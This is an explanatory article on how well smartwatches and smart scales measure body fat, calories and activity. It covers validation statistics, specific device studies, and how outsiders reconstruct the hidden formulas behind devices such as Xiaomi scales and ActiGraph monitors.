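Nightly heart rate variability figures differ between manufacturers in the same way. In *Wearable technologies for health research*, Roos and Slavich (2023) point out that a figure taken only from deep sleep also depends on whether the device identified the sleep stages correctly. They think the differences between manufacturers matter less in a study that follows the same people over time, but matter a lot when researchers try to combine results from several studies.

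Suppose one team reports an average heart rate variability of 55 milliseconds in nurses, and another team, using a different brand of device, reports 48 in teachers. The nurses may have healthier hearts, or the brands may average different hours of the night. If both companies publish their definitions, as several do for this measure, a reader can at least see whether the hours differ. If they don't, the teams could test both devices on the same people and work out a conversion, but it might not hold for people who sleep differently.

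Composite scores such as readiness are even harder to compare across brands, because they have no shared definition, even in principle. Two brands can both report a readiness of 70 without measuring the same thing.

### Closed software in the laboratory

Many researchers who object to secret algorithms run their statistics in commercial packages whose source code they have never seen. Sleep laboratories rely on technicians who can't fully explain their judgements, and two technicians may label the same half-minute of sleep differently. If researchers can work with these methods, it is fair to ask why a secret equation in a scale should be a special problem.

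The code of commercial statistics software is secret, but methods such as linear regression are defined in textbooks, so anyone who doubts a result can run the same data through a free program and compare the coefficients. Kyle's 343 sets of measurements should produce the same equation in any of these programs. Nobody can check a scale's body fat formula this way, because there is no public description of what the formula is supposed to calculate. The software's user also has the input data, whereas a scale may never show its owner the resistance it measured.

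Sleep technicians apply published scoring rules to a stored recording. When two of them disagree, a third can look at the same half-minute of brain waves and say which rule applies, and anyone can see how much they disagree and where. If a watch shows only "REM, 1 hour 40 minutes", a second scorer has no recording to check that total against.

The objection is stronger against specialised research devices. Many sleep studies use wrist motion sensors with the Cole-Kripke and Sadeh formulas, published in 1992 and 1994. These formulas take "activity counts" as input. The original studies used a device that counted how often the motion signal crossed zero, while ActiGraph, a leading maker of research devices, defines a count differently. Walch and Chee describe a comparison in which Cepni and colleagues ran identical motion data through ActiGraph's own software and GGIR, a free open-source package.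 The two programs gave significantly different sleep results, although both were supposed to be running the same published formulas.

So those researchers had been relying on a black box too, even though it used a published equation. They had the formula but not an exact account of what went into it, much like someone with Kyle's equation and a scale with an unfamiliar electrode layout. Walch and Chee suspect that people who praise research-grade devices as "validated" often mean only that the devices don't change very much.

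This is a good argument against treating consumer devices as uniquely bad. But secrecy is still harmful, because Cepni's team could find the discrepancy only with the raw motion data and an open program to process them. ActiGraph has published its method for calculating counts, but Walch and Chee still couldn't tell how its software scales those counts before applying the two formulas.

### Measuring without explaining

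Infante Sanchez and Bourazeri (2026), in *Exploring clinician preferences for visualizing wearable health data*, write that undisclosed algorithms hinder validation and make comparative research difficult. Their claim about comparison is stronger, because a laboratory can still validate a closed device on its own participants, and the error it measures is as valid as it would be for an open device.

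When an equation is secret, outside researchers can't tell whether an error measured in one group applies to another. Suppose a laboratory scans 60 students and finds that a scale overstates their body fat by an average of three percentage points, and a physiotherapist wants to know whether to expect the same error for a patient of 75. If the scale used Kyle's equation, the physiotherapist would know that it has no age term, that its calibration population included people of that age, and that the patient's reactance would have to account for any loss of muscle. If it used Deurenberg's, the patient's age alone would raise the estimate by several points compared with a student's. With a secret equation, the physiotherapist has no good reason to expect either the same error or a different one. The only way to find out is to scan older people too, and to repeat the scans after the next update.

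For body fat, then, the claim is true as Albert and Delano word it, but not as Pasquale does. Secrecy hinders outsiders more in explaining an error, or predicting it in other people, than in measuring it. Pasquale's version fits readiness scores better, because there is no reference method against which to measure their error. Researchers could still check whether people run faster on days when the score is high. If people don't, the maker can reply that the score was never meant to predict running, and nobody outside the company could show otherwise.

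## What does testing a device against a laboratory method show?

Researchers measure a device's error with a validation study. They recruit volunteers, usually ask them to avoid food, drink and exercise for some hours beforehand, and measure each person with both the device and the reference method during one visit, before the body has time to change. Each person contributes a pair of numbers. Researchers can compare these pairs in several ways, which can rank the same two devices in opposite orders.

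### Two imaginary scales

Suppose DXA puts five people at 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35% body fat. Scale A shows 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, which is five points too low every time. Scale B shows 12, 24, 23, 34 and 32, which is wrong by two to four points for each person, but its errors average zero because the high and low readings cancel out.

| | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 5 points too low | 0 |
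| Mean absolute percentage error | 21.9% | 14.0% |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Concordance | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Limits of agreement | 5 too low for everyone | 7.2 too low to 7.2 too high |

The bias is the average error, with overestimates offsetting underestimates. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) ignores the direction of each error and divides it by the person's reference value. A five-point error therefore counts as 33% for the leanest person here and 14% for the person with the most fat.

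Correlation ignores a constant error, which is how scale A gets a perfect 1.00 while being wrong about everyone. Lin's concordance coefficient is stricter, because it reaches 1 only if the device and the reference give the same numbers:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (device variance + reference variance + bias²)

The variances measure how spread out each set of readings is, and the covariance measures how much the two sets rise and fall together. For scale A all three are 50, so the concordance is 100 / (50 + 50 + 25) = 0.80.

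Limits of agreement show how far a device's reading for one person is likely to be from the reference. Researchers multiply the standard deviation of the differences between device and reference by 1.96, then add the result to the bias and subtract it from the bias to get the two limits. If the errors follow a bell curve, the differences for about 95% of people fall between these limits.

Scale B looks better on most of these measures. But someone who knows scale A's bias can add five points and be right every time, while no such correction would work for scale B.

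An ordinary significance test checks whether a device's bias differs from zero, and a small study can easily miss a large bias and report "no significant difference". An equivalence test guards against this mistake. Researchers choose a tolerable margin in advance, and the device passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its bias, the range of values the data leave plausible, lies within that margin. A small study has a wide interval, so the device tends to fail.

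### A smartwatch and a clinic analyser

Carrier, Melvin and colleagues (2025), in *Wearables for health monitoring*, compared two impedance devices with DXA in 108 adults (56 women and 52 men, aged 18 to 77) who exercised at least three days a week. One device was the Samsung Galaxy Watch5, whose wearer rests two fingers on metal contacts for up to a minute. The other was the InBody 770, a clinic analyser that sends current between the hands and feet. Samsung paid for the study but, according to Carrier and colleagues, had no role in analysing the data or submitting the paper.

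The bias and limits below are DXA minus device, in percentage points, so a minus sign means that the device read too high.

| | Correlation | Concordance | MAPE | Bias | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body fat, watch | 0.93 | 0.91 | 14.4% | −0.88 | −7.85 to 6.1 |
| Body fat, InBody | 0.96 | 0.86 | 21.3% | 4.58 | −0.47 to 9.63 |
| Muscle, watch | 0.92 | 0.45 | 20.3% | −6.46 | −10.65 to −2.27 |
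| Muscle, InBody | 0.89 | 0.25 | 36.1% | −11.68 | −16.52 to −6.84 |

Like scale A, the InBody had the higher correlation with DXA for body fat, but its bias was five times as large as the watch's. The watch, like scale B, was nearly right on average, but for someone with 25% fat by DXA it could show anything from about 19% to 33%.

Carrier and colleagues conclude that the watch did as well as the clinic analyser and sometimes better, which is true of the displayed readings. But if a clinic added 4.6 points to every InBody reading, the remaining errors would be up to about 5 points either way, compared with 7 for the watch.

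Skeletal muscle gives the starkest contrast between correlation and agreement. The watch's correlation was 0.92, yet both its limits are negative, so it overstated muscle for almost everyone. Some of this may be a matter of definition, because DXA detects lean tissue and has to estimate how much of it is muscle. (The paper also gives the watch's mean muscle reading as 37.1%. The separate figures for men and women imply about 39.1%, which fits the reported bias.)

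Carrier and colleagues counted a device as valid only if it had a MAPE below 10%, a concordance above 0.7 and a bias equivalent to zero within 5% of the DXA average. They call these thresholds relatively liberal. Only the watch's body fat reading for women met all three, with a MAPE of 9.2%, compared with 19.9% for men.

Part of that gap comes from how the percentages are calculated. The average error, ignoring direction, was 2.5 points for women and 3.3 for men, a much smaller difference than the one in percentages. Women in the study averaged 30% fat and men 20%, so the same error in points is a smaller percentage for women. The equivalence margin also grows with the average, and was 1.5 points for women and 1.0 for men.

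The watch's bias also changed with body fat. The paper's regression line for the whole group is roughly

watch reading = 0.83 × DXA + 5.11

According to this line, the watch would show 17.6% for a person with 15% fat, 30.0% for a person with 30%, and 42.5% for a person with 45%. It overestimates fat in lean people and underestimates it in heavy people, so its small average error depends partly on having both in the same sample.

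Samsung had also funded an earlier test of its watches in 75 people. Shepherd Research Lab's *Samsung Bioimpedance System Evaluation Study* summarises the result as accurate "after systematic correction", but a person who has only the watch can't make that correction.

### One scale, two opposite errors

Collier, McCraw and colleagues (2020), in *Withings Body Cardio Versus Gold Standards of Pulse-Wave Velocity and Body Composition*, tested a Withings scale on ten male and ten female students, all white and aged 18 to 25. The reference was the Bod Pod, an air-displacement chamber. On average the scale overstated fat by 2.9 kg, with limits of agreement from 2.9 kg too low to 8.7 kg too high. (The abstract labels these limits a 95% confidence interval, which would describe the uncertainty of the average and be much narrower.)

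The scale's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 25.8% for fat mass and 5.6% for fat-free mass, and a manufacturer could truthfully quote either figure. The scale gets one mass by subtracting the other from body weight, so both are off by the same number of kilograms. For someone with 14 kg of fat and 56 kg of fat-free mass, a 3 kg error is 21% of the fat mass and 5% of the fat-free mass.

Collier and colleagues judged the scale against a limit of 1.5%, which they took from an earlier comparison of the Bod Pod with DXA. For someone with 14 kg of fat, that allows an error of 210 grams. Even the Bod Pod isn't that accurate for individuals. *Percent body fat estimations in college men using field and laboratory methods* compared it with a model that also includes body water, and found that it could be about 5.4 percentage points too high or too low, which is 3.8 kg for a 70 kg student.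 If the Bod Pod's errors are independent of the scale's, they could account for around two-fifths of the variance in Collier's comparison. They don't explain the 2.9 kg bias, because they were almost evenly balanced in both directions. Failing the 1.5% test is therefore weak evidence about the scale's accuracy, but the bias is still a problem.

*Accuracy of Smart Scales on Weight and Body Composition* reports the opposite bias for the same model. Frija-Masson, Mullaert and colleagues (2021) tested it at a Paris hospital on 48 patients, with a median age of 51, who were having DXA scans because of obesity or a chronic condition such as kidney disease. The scale understated fat by a median of 3.7 kg, and by 8 kg or more in a quarter of the patients.

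A formula that pulls readings towards the middle would read high in lean students and low in heavier patients. But within the hospital group, Frija-Masson and colleagues found no link between the scale's error and a patient's body fat. They say that the group may have been too small to reveal one, or that the error may depend on something missing from the "secret regression". The patients also hadn't fasted, many were ill, the two studies used different reference methods, and Withings may have changed the software between them. A healthy 50-year-old can't tell from either result which way to correct a Body Cardio reading.

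### Fifteen devices at once

At Texas Tech University, 73 healthy adults stood on or held fifteen impedance devices in random order. Fourteen were consumer models costing $24 to $349, and one was a research instrument. The study, *Assessing the reliability and cross-sectional and longitudinal validity of fifteen bioelectrical impedance analysis devices* (Siedler, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), compared them with a four-compartment model, which combines body weight, volume, bone mineral and water, as Sun and colleagues' reference did. The model's water measurement came from another impedance instrument, however, and could share some of the devices' errors.

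The devices' biases ranged from 3.5 points too low to 11.7 points too high. Without the worst device, the largest overestimate was 3.6 points. Five of the fifteen devices passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points: the research instrument, three ordinary foot-to-foot scales and one consumer scale with hand electrodes.

Six devices overestimated low values and underestimated high ones, as Samsung's watch did. Siedler and colleagues suggest that makers may restrict the output to a "normal" range, or may have fitted their equations to people who were too similar. A least-squares equation can also produce this pattern when the developer has done everything properly, because it can't reproduce variation that its inputs don't explain, so its estimates vary less than the true values. The effect is strongest when the inputs explain little of the variation.

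Each volunteer also stepped off every device and immediately back on. On five foot-to-foot scales, the second reading never differed from the first by more than 0.1 points, while the largest difference on any device was 2.5. Siedler and colleagues found this consistency suspicious and think the software may recognise the user and hold the figure steady for a few minutes. If so, owners who weigh themselves twice to check a reading are just seeing the first result again.

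### Do the readings at least follow change?

Withings responds to doubts about accuracy by saying that owners need the trend. In its post about the Body Scan, which had a correlation of 0.99 with DXA, the company argues that "trend-tracking is precisely what a 99% correlation measures".

The correlation in that study doesn't show whether the scale can track changes in a person's fat mass. The 80 participants had their scan and weighings on one occasion, so the correlation describes only differences between people. A scale that showed each owner's true fat mass on the first day and then repeated that number forever would correlate perfectly with DXA on the first day, but it would never detect any change.

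Albert and Delano also recommend following the trend, which removes an error only if the error stays constant as the body changes. Only repeated tests on the same people can show whether it does, and Carrier's volunteers each visited only once.

Siedler and colleagues ran such a test. Thirty-seven of their volunteers came back after 12 to 16 weeks. By the reference method, their changes in body fat ranged from a 5-point loss to a 7.5-point gain, with an average of almost zero. Concordance between the change a device measured and the true change ranged from 0.37 to 0.78. Seven of the fifteen devices underestimated both losses and gains.

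The frozen scale, whose display never changes, would have shown no change for all 37 people, with a typical error (root mean square) of about 2.9 points. The real devices' typical errors ranged from 1.9 to 2.9 points, so the best had about a third less error than the frozen scale and the worst did no better. Nine devices passed an equivalence test for change with a margin of 1 point, but the average change was so small that the frozen scale would have come very close to passing too.

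Six consumer models, however, tracked change about as well as the research instrument, and models with hand electrodes generally did better than foot-to-foot scales. The volunteers had not been asked to diet, and a device that misses a 2-point change might still register a 10-point one. The advice to follow the trend is reasonable for some scales and poor for others, and a buyer can't tell which from a correlation measured on one day.

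Owners can reduce random error by weighing themselves at the same time of day, ideally within half an hour of waking, as Withings advises, and by averaging readings over several days, as Siedler and colleagues recommend. If a single morning's reading has a random error of 1 point, the difference between two such readings has an error of about 1.4 points, compared with about 0.5 points for the difference between two seven-day averages. Averaging won't correct an equation that underestimates the change.

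According to the expert guide *Methodological standards for body composition assessment*, a change is meaningful only if it exceeds both the device's error and the body's ordinary variation. In Siedler's immediate repeat weighings, a change of 1.4 points was enough to exceed the measurement error on every device. The threshold would be higher for readings taken on different days.

Samsung is more cautious about its product than Withings is. Samsung's *Measure your body composition with the Galaxy Watch series* warns against using the information for self-diagnosis, clinical decisions or "self-monitoring". Ruling out self-monitoring rules out following a trend, which is the main reason a wearer would want the feature.

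### Calories, sleep and readiness

A University of Michigan paper put smartwatch accuracy in the news in September 2026. Nautilus' *Your Smartwatch May Not be as Smart as You Think It Is* (2026) quoted Adam Lepley, one of the researchers, as saying that many watches are better at tracking trends than at making precise measurements. The paper, *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (Lepley, Davis and colleagues, 2026), reviews other people's tests and adds no new ones. The researchers chose which studies to include themselves instead of following a systematic search protocol.

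| Number on the watch | Accuracy in the studies they reviewed |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, at rest or steady effort | MAPE generally below 10% |
| VO2 max | MAPE of about 5–13% |
| Calories burned | Errors often above 10–20% |
| Asleep or awake | At least 95% of sleep detected |
| Sleep stage | 50–86% detected, depending on stage and device |
| Sweat loss | MAPE of about 25–33% |
| Readiness or recovery | No reference method |

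Accuracy tends to fall as the software has to infer more from the sensor signal, though the rows don't share a scale. The 95% for sleep doesn't show that a watch can tell sleep from wakefulness, because a watch that labelled the entire night as sleep would detect 100% of it. Lepley and colleagues report that watches tend to mistake lying still for sleeping. Lepley also worked on the Samsung study with Carrier, so the review's passage on body fat doesn't independently confirm that study's result.

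How accurate a watch's calorie estimates appear can depend on which readings the researchers exclude. Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates*, had 58 Hispanic adults pedal a recumbent bicycle while wearing several watches and a mask that analysed their breath. Apple's watch overestimated the calories by 22 on average, Samsung's by 57 and Garmin's by 69. Fitbit's bias was only 3 calories after the researchers removed seven readings that were more than four and a half times the true value. With those readings included, it was 129 calories, the largest of the four.

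*Comparative Validity of Smartwatch-Derived Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure* tested the same four brands during endurance exercise and found that all underestimated calories, Garmin by 62 and Apple by 32. The exercise, the participants and some of the models may all have contributed to the reversal. *Criterion Validity of Smartwatches for Measuring Heart Rate and Energy Expenditure* tested watches during weight training. It limits its results to the hardware and firmware it used, and notes that the data can't identify the cause of the errors because the algorithms are proprietary.

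In Kostrna's study, calorie errors grew with body fat on every brand. The researchers measured body fat with a handheld Omron impedance device, which is itself a consumer black box, like the four devices whose errors they were trying to explain. If the Omron overestimated low body fat and underestimated high body fat, as the handheld device in Siedler's study did, it would distort the relation they found between body fat and error, though probably not reverse it.

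### How many people a subgroup needs

Carrier's watch passed for women and failed for men, but the study was too small to show that the watch's bias differs between the sexes.

The watch's limits of agreement for body fat are 13.95 points apart. Since they extend 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the bias, the standard deviation of the individual errors is 13.95 / 3.92, or about 3.6 points. Suppose researchers want to detect a 2-point difference in bias between two groups. By the usual convention, they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding a real difference, which correspond to the 1.96 and 0.84 in this formula:

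people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3.56² / 2² ≈ 50

Carrier and colleagues had just enough men and women for that. But they found biases of 1.26 points for men and 0.52 for women, a difference of 0.74. Detecting a difference that small would take about 360 people in each group.

Most studies have far fewer people in the groups that sceptics worry about. Siedler's sample included three Black participants. With a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the standard error of their average is about 2 points, as large as the difference the researchers would be looking for. Kostrna and colleagues recruited people with a range of skin tones and found no clear effect on calorie errors, but only four of the 58 had the darkest type included, so the result is very weak evidence that skin tone doesn't matter.

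With fifty people in each, the 120 combinations of sex, age, ethnicity and build in the earlier example would take 6,000 scans instead of 2,400. Testing whether the gap between men and women is 2 points wider in one ethnic group than in another takes about 100 people in each of the four groups (the men and women of each ethnicity). Detecting a difference of 1 point instead of 2 would quadruple all these figures.

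Laboratories could reach such numbers by pooling their data. Kostrna and colleagues have posted theirs online, and Carrier and colleagues offer theirs to other researchers. But pooled results describe a single product only if every laboratory tested the same model with the same software. Carrier and colleagues published their Galaxy Watch5 results in November 2025, about three years after the watch went on sale, and Samsung had already replaced it with newer models by then.

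## Can outsiders work out the hidden equation?

An owner can test how a scale uses their age, without volunteers or a scanner, by changing the age in the app and checking whether the body fat figure changes. In an input-variation test like this, the tester changes one input, keeps the others the same and records how much the output changes. The test can't show whether the reading is accurate, because it involves no reference method, but it can reveal parts of the manufacturer's secret equation.

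### The arithmetic

Most impedance devices use a regression equation, according to *Recovering tissue volumes from a single bioimpedance spectrum*. If the equation simply adds up terms, as Kyle's does, changing only the age changes only the age term. The tester can then subtract one result from the other to get the age coefficient times the difference in years.

Scales usually display body fat as a percentage, so the tester has to convert between kilograms and percentage points. A term in the equation that adds k kilograms of fat-free mass lowers the body fat reading by 100 × k / weight percentage points, with weight in kilograms. For a 70 kg person, one extra kilogram of fat-free mass lowers the reading by about 1.4 points.

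Suppose a scale secretly uses Deurenberg's equation. For the imaginary woman who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg, it shows 28.8% body fat with her age set to 20 and 30.6% with it set to 30. If the display moves in steps of 0.1, each figure may be off by up to 0.05, so the difference of 1.8 points may be off by up to 0.1. Dividing by ten years gives an age effect of 0.18 points per year, give or take 0.01, which is about 0.126 kg of fat-free mass per year. Comparing age 20 with age 70, which gives 37.8%, cuts the margin to 0.002. The wider gap helps only if the effect is linear, so the tester should also try some ages in between.

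Weight and resistance come from the body, and the tester can't type them in. Weight is easy to change by picking up a 10 kg dumbbell. On a foot-to-foot scale the current runs through the legs, so the resistance should stay about the same. If the scale used Kyle's equation, the woman's reading would go from 30.7% of 70 kg to 36.5% of 80 kg. Her fat-free mass would therefore go from 48.5 to 50.8 kg, and 2.3 kg for an extra ten gives the weight coefficient, 0.23. (Some scales may repeat a user's last figure for a few minutes, as Siedler and colleagues suspected, so the tester should wait between weighings.)

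The effect of resistance is harder to work out because many scales never display the resistance they measure. A tester can change the height in the profile to see how the result varies with height squared, but that effect also depends on the person's resistance. If the equation multiplies height squared by 0.518 and divides it by resistance, the tester would learn only that the first number divided by the second is about 0.001, and couldn't work out either one.

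In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) worked out how many readings it takes to recover a whole equation when a company lets customers send data to a secret model over the internet and charges for each prediction. One common kind of model, logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Reversing that conversion turns each reading into a linear equation. A model with d inputs has d coefficients and a constant, so finding them takes exactly d + 1 readings, as long as no reading merely repeats information in the others. The researchers trained such models themselves, as stand-ins for other people's, and needed 41 queries on average to recover each one. At Google's prices, that would have cost less than ten cents.

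An equation with Kyle's four inputs and constant therefore needs five readings. A sixth is worth taking because it can reveal that the tester guessed the wrong form for the equation. With only five readings, the equation's five numbers can be made to fit even when the guess is wrong.

### What owners found by changing their profiles

Albert's reading fell by ten percentage points when Delano switched the gender setting. In Kyle's equation, the same switch changes the result by 4.229 kg. In percentage points, that is 422.9 divided by body weight in kg, which gives 6 points at 70 kg and 10 points only at 42 kg. If "ten" was rounded from anything between 9.5 and 10.5, a weight between 40 and 45 kg would fit.

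Few adults weigh so little, so the Withings scale probably gave the gender setting more influence than Kyle's equation does. This isn't proof, because Albert and Delano don't report Albert's weight or the two readings, and a difference in foot contact could have contributed to the drop if Albert stepped on the scale again after the switch.

A single switch also can't show how the software arrives at ten points. It might add a fixed number of kilograms of fat-free mass for men, subtract a fixed number of points from the final percentage, or use a separate equation for each sex, as Sun and colleagues did. A second person of a different weight would help to tell these apart:

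| What the software does for a man | Effect at 50 kg | Effect at 100 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 7 kg of fat-free mass | 14 points | 7 points |
| Subtracts 10 points of body fat | 10 points | 10 points |
| Uses a separate equation | Depends on the other inputs | Depends on the other inputs |

In the thread *Body Analysing Scales* on the Quantified Self forum, where people discuss data about themselves, a user asked whether anyone had worked out which published equations commercial scales use. The user had spent five minutes on the Withings website and reported that switching between the company's normal and Japanese formulas changed the body fat figure by a constant 5 points. The normal formula also seemed to include an age term of −0.12 per year.

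This was an informal test, and the user gave no readings and didn't say how many profiles they had tried. The minus sign is odd because it would give an older profile less body fat, whereas Deurenberg's equation gives it more. If the user meant kilograms of fat-free mass, −0.12 would be close to the 0.126 kg per year that Deurenberg's equation subtracts, but one similar coefficient isn't enough to identify an equation. The flat 5 points are easier to interpret, if they hold for other people too. Two regressions fitted separately to Japanese and non-Japanese people would almost certainly have different multipliers as well, so a flat shift looks more like an adjustment to an existing formula.

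The same user spent another five minutes on a Salter scale and worked out part of its equation for body water. The user found the coefficients for age and sex, which anyone can change in the profile, but left those for weight and resistance as the unknowns X and Y.

Owners can also switch athlete mode on or off. Consumer Reports advises buyers to leave it off unless they are training for the Olympics, because it shows less body fat than they have.

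### The Xiaomi reconstructions

Hobbyists have got much further with scales from the Chinese company Xiaomi, because those scales send the impedance, an input that is usually hidden, to the phone along with the weight. Outsiders lacked only the formula. *Integrating Xiaomi Mi Scale*, a thread on a home-automation forum, noted that the open-source app openScale recorded only weight from these scales because of the company's "not transparent impedance calculation". Forum members suspected that Xiaomi's phone app contained the formula and downloaded the app to look for it, but they stopped at some compiled files that none of them could read.

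Other people later produced a working version. The program *Xiaomi_Scale_Body_Metrics.py* starts with this equation, with height in metres:

lean mass = 12.226 + 9.058 × height² + 0.32 × weight − 0.0068 × impedance − 0.0542 × age

The program then subtracts 9.25 kg for a woman aged 49 or younger, 7.25 kg for an older woman or 0.8 kg for a man. Finally, it multiplies the result by a factor between 0.96 and 1.05 that depends on sex, weight and, for some women, height.

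Put the imaginary woman into it, aged 40 and with a resistance of 500 ohms:

| | Kyle's equation | Xiaomi reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Entered as a woman | 30.7% | 35.0% |
| Entered as a man | 24.7% | 22.2% |
| A woman with 600 ohms instead of 500 | 37.8% | 36.0% |

The electrical reading has little effect in the reconstructed equation. Another 100 ohms adds only 1 point, compared with 7 in Kyle's equation, and even an impedance of zero would lower the woman's figure by less than 5 points. The figure depends almost entirely on her height, weight, age and sex, none of which requires an electrical measurement.

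Switching the gender setting changes her result by almost 13 points, and by 10 for someone of the same height who weighs about 90 kg. Nothing connects this formula to Withings', but it shows that a user needn't be unusually light for the switch to make a ten-point difference.

The reconstruction also contains jumps. The woman's estimated body fat falls from 35.7% to 33.0% on her fiftieth birthday. If she weighs 70 kg and corrects her height from 160 to 161 cm, the estimate falls by about 2 points. Such jumps can mislead a tester who assumes a straight line. Someone who compared only the ages 40 and 60 would see the estimate fall by 0.06 points a year, although the formula raises it by 0.08 points a year at every age except 50. Something similar might explain the odd minus sign in the forum user's age term.

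The program calculates body water from the fat percentage, taking 70% of whatever isn't fat and adjusting the result up or down by 2%. If a scale calculates body water this way, the water figure tells its owner nothing beyond the fat percentage. If the fat percentage is above 63, the program shows 75 instead.

According to *MiScale Exporter*, an app that uses a reconstruction of this kind, the exact algorithm is unknown and the approximation is satisfactory, with slight differences from Xiaomi's figures that it doesn't quantify. The thresholds and caps are so peculiar that somebody probably copied them from code instead of fitting them to readings, but comments in the program mark a few of the other formulas as guesses. Until someone compares a few hundred readings from Xiaomi's app with the program's output, it will be unclear whether the jumps come from Xiaomi's algorithm or the hobbyists'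 reconstruction.

### Resistors instead of people

A resistor is much better than a person for testing a scale, because its resistance is known and hardly changes, while a person's is unknown and changes during the day.

Kim, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Assessment of bioelectrical impedance analysis devices for data reliability*, built an imitation body at Korea's national measurement institute, with adjustable circuits for two arms, two legs and a trunk. They connected it to two professional analysers, the ACCUNIQ BC720 and the InBody 770, the clinic model that Carrier's team compared with a watch. One analyser agreed with a laboratory meter to within 1%. In one test at 50 kHz, the two analysers' readings of the same circuits differed by as much as 20% for the limbs and more than 50% for the trunk, and their body water figures differed by about 50%. The paper labels the analysers model A and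 model B without identifying which is which, so a clinic that owns one can't tell whether it has the one that matched the laboratory meter.

The researchers also found that changing the measured impedance by 10% altered the calculated body fat by about 10% on both machines. In Kyle's equation, a 10% rise in the imaginary woman's resistance adds 2.7 kg to her 21.5 kg of fat, or 13%. The same rise adds about 1% in the Xiaomi reconstruction. The professional analysers therefore seem to rely on measured impedance far more than the reconstructed bathroom scale does.

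*Metrology in Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis (BIA)* (Brantlov, Jødal and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking analysers routinely against circuits of known value. A circuit has no fat, so no fat percentage the machine shows can be correct, but a tester can use the circuit as a known input to study the equation.

The same approach should work on a bathroom scale. An outsider could control every input by putting 70 kg of gym weights on the platform with a jig like the one Withings used on its clinic scale. Raising the resistance from 500 to 600 ohms would show whether the scale behaved more like Kyle's equation or the Xiaomi reconstruction. The tester could also repeat the same weighing every month. Changes in hydration or stance couldn't affect the jig's reading, so if it suddenly dropped by two points, a software update would be the likely cause.

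### Watches on a shaker table

For motion sensors, a machine can supply the known input. White, Finnegan and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of raw accelerometry data from ActiGraph, Apple Watch, Garmin, and Fitbit*, clamped 40 devices, ten of each make, to a table that moves in small circles. They ran the table at seven speeds, from 0.6 to 3.2 turns per second, and used apps that record raw sensor data, bypassing the makers' algorithms.

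Devices of the same make agreed well with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the Apple Watches scored 0.99, the ActiGraph research monitors 0.97, and the Garmin and Fitbit watches 0.88. No make matched the table's acceleration to within 10%, and Garmin was furthest from it.

The comparison with the table is less secure. The paper's formula gives an acceleration of about 391 thousandths of gravity at the top speed, but the abstract lists 124.7. The researchers also subtracted gravity from the total acceleration each device recorded. Because the table moves horizontally and gravity acts vertically, a perfect sensor processed this way would give √(1 + 0.391²) − 1, or 74 thousandths, at the top speed. Its average over the seven speeds would be about 22, and the Garmin watches averaged 24. Garmin, which ranked worst in the paper, may therefore have been one of the best makes.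 The agreement between devices of the same make doesn't depend on the reference values.

Even a perfect result on the table would clear only the sensor, not the makers' activity algorithms.

### ActiGraph's counts

Outsiders have reconstructed one hidden algorithm, which produces ActiGraph's "activity counts", in enough detail that their version can be checked against what the company later published. ActiGraph's monitors had featured in more than 20,000 papers by the end of 2021.

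In *Quantification of acceleration as activity counts in ActiGraph wearable* (2022), Neishabouri, Nguyen and colleagues trace the word "count" to wristwatches that researchers adapted to measure hyperactive children. A loose weight moved the hands whenever the child moved, so the researcher could read the amount of movement off the dial. ActiGraph's electronic version filters the acceleration signal to keep movements at human speeds, ignores very weak ones, divides the rest into levels and adds up the levels over an interval such as ten seconds. The company had published only some of the details, so researchers who used another brand couldn't compare their results with studies that used ActiGraph counts. An earlier team had built a version from ActiGraph's specifications that explained 94% of the variation in counts but was poor at sorting activity into light, moderate and vigorous.

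In *Generating ActiGraph counts from raw acceleration recorded by an alternative monitor*, Brønd, Andersen and Arvidsson (2017) experimented on the software instead of relying on the specifications. By then, ActiGraph's filtering ran on the researcher's own computer, in a program that read data files in a documented format. Brønd and colleagues wrote a file simulating 100 smooth back-and-forth motions of equal strength, each lasting five minutes, at frequencies from one cycle every 100 seconds to ten cycles a second. The counts at each frequency showed how much of the motion the filter let through.

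Next they kept the frequency constant and raised the strength in tiny steps. No counts appeared below 0.068 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, although the company's specification put the threshold at 0.05 g. Above 2.13 g the counts levelled off. These tests vary frequency and strength in the same way that other input-variation tests vary age and gender.

Nine people then wore an ActiGraph and a rival monitor for 24 hours. When applied to the rival's data, the reconstruction gave activity totals that were 2.2% too high on average. Individual totals ranged from 0.5% too low to 4.7% too high.

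In 2022 ActiGraph published the algorithm and its code. The outsiders had estimated the threshold correctly. The company's code discards anything below level 4 on a scale whose top level, 128, corresponds to Brønd's 2.13 g, so the threshold is 4/128 of 2.13 g, or 0.067 g. But they had the wrong filter, a 20th-order design instead of ActiGraph's simpler 7th-order one. Two filters with different formulas can let through nearly the same movements, so a reconstruction can produce good results even if some of its parts differ from the original's.

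ActiGraph's paper, most of whose authors worked for the company, expresses reservations about the reconstruction. It reports that the two versions could differ by around 150 counts in single ten-second intervals for some participants, and that the errors grew with the intensity of the movement. Clevenger, Mackintosh and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Child and Adolescent Physical Activity Levels*, compared the versions in 488 children who wore a monitor for a week. Brønd was a co-author, so neither paper came from a neutral team. They also found that differences grew with intensity, but the estimates of moderate-to-vigorous activity differed by only 1.4 to 2.6 minutes a day. The two findings are compatible because errors in short intervals largely cancel over a day, which made the reconstruction good enough for daily totals but riskier to use for a single sprint.

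Because the algorithm's seven steps had been published, researchers did not have to infer them. They programmed the steps themselves for *Algorithm Validation for Quantifying ActiGraph™ Physical Activity Metrics*, a study of people with back pain.

### Where it gets harder

Measuring at several frequencies multiplies the number of unknowns. Multi-frequency devices typically use three to six, according to Brantlov and colleagues. A machine that records resistance and reactance at six frequencies in five parts of the body has 60 electrical inputs. Height, weight, age and sex bring the total to 64, so even a linear equation would take 65 readings to solve. Nobody can change one electrical input in a living body without changing others, so the tester would need an imitation body like Kim's.

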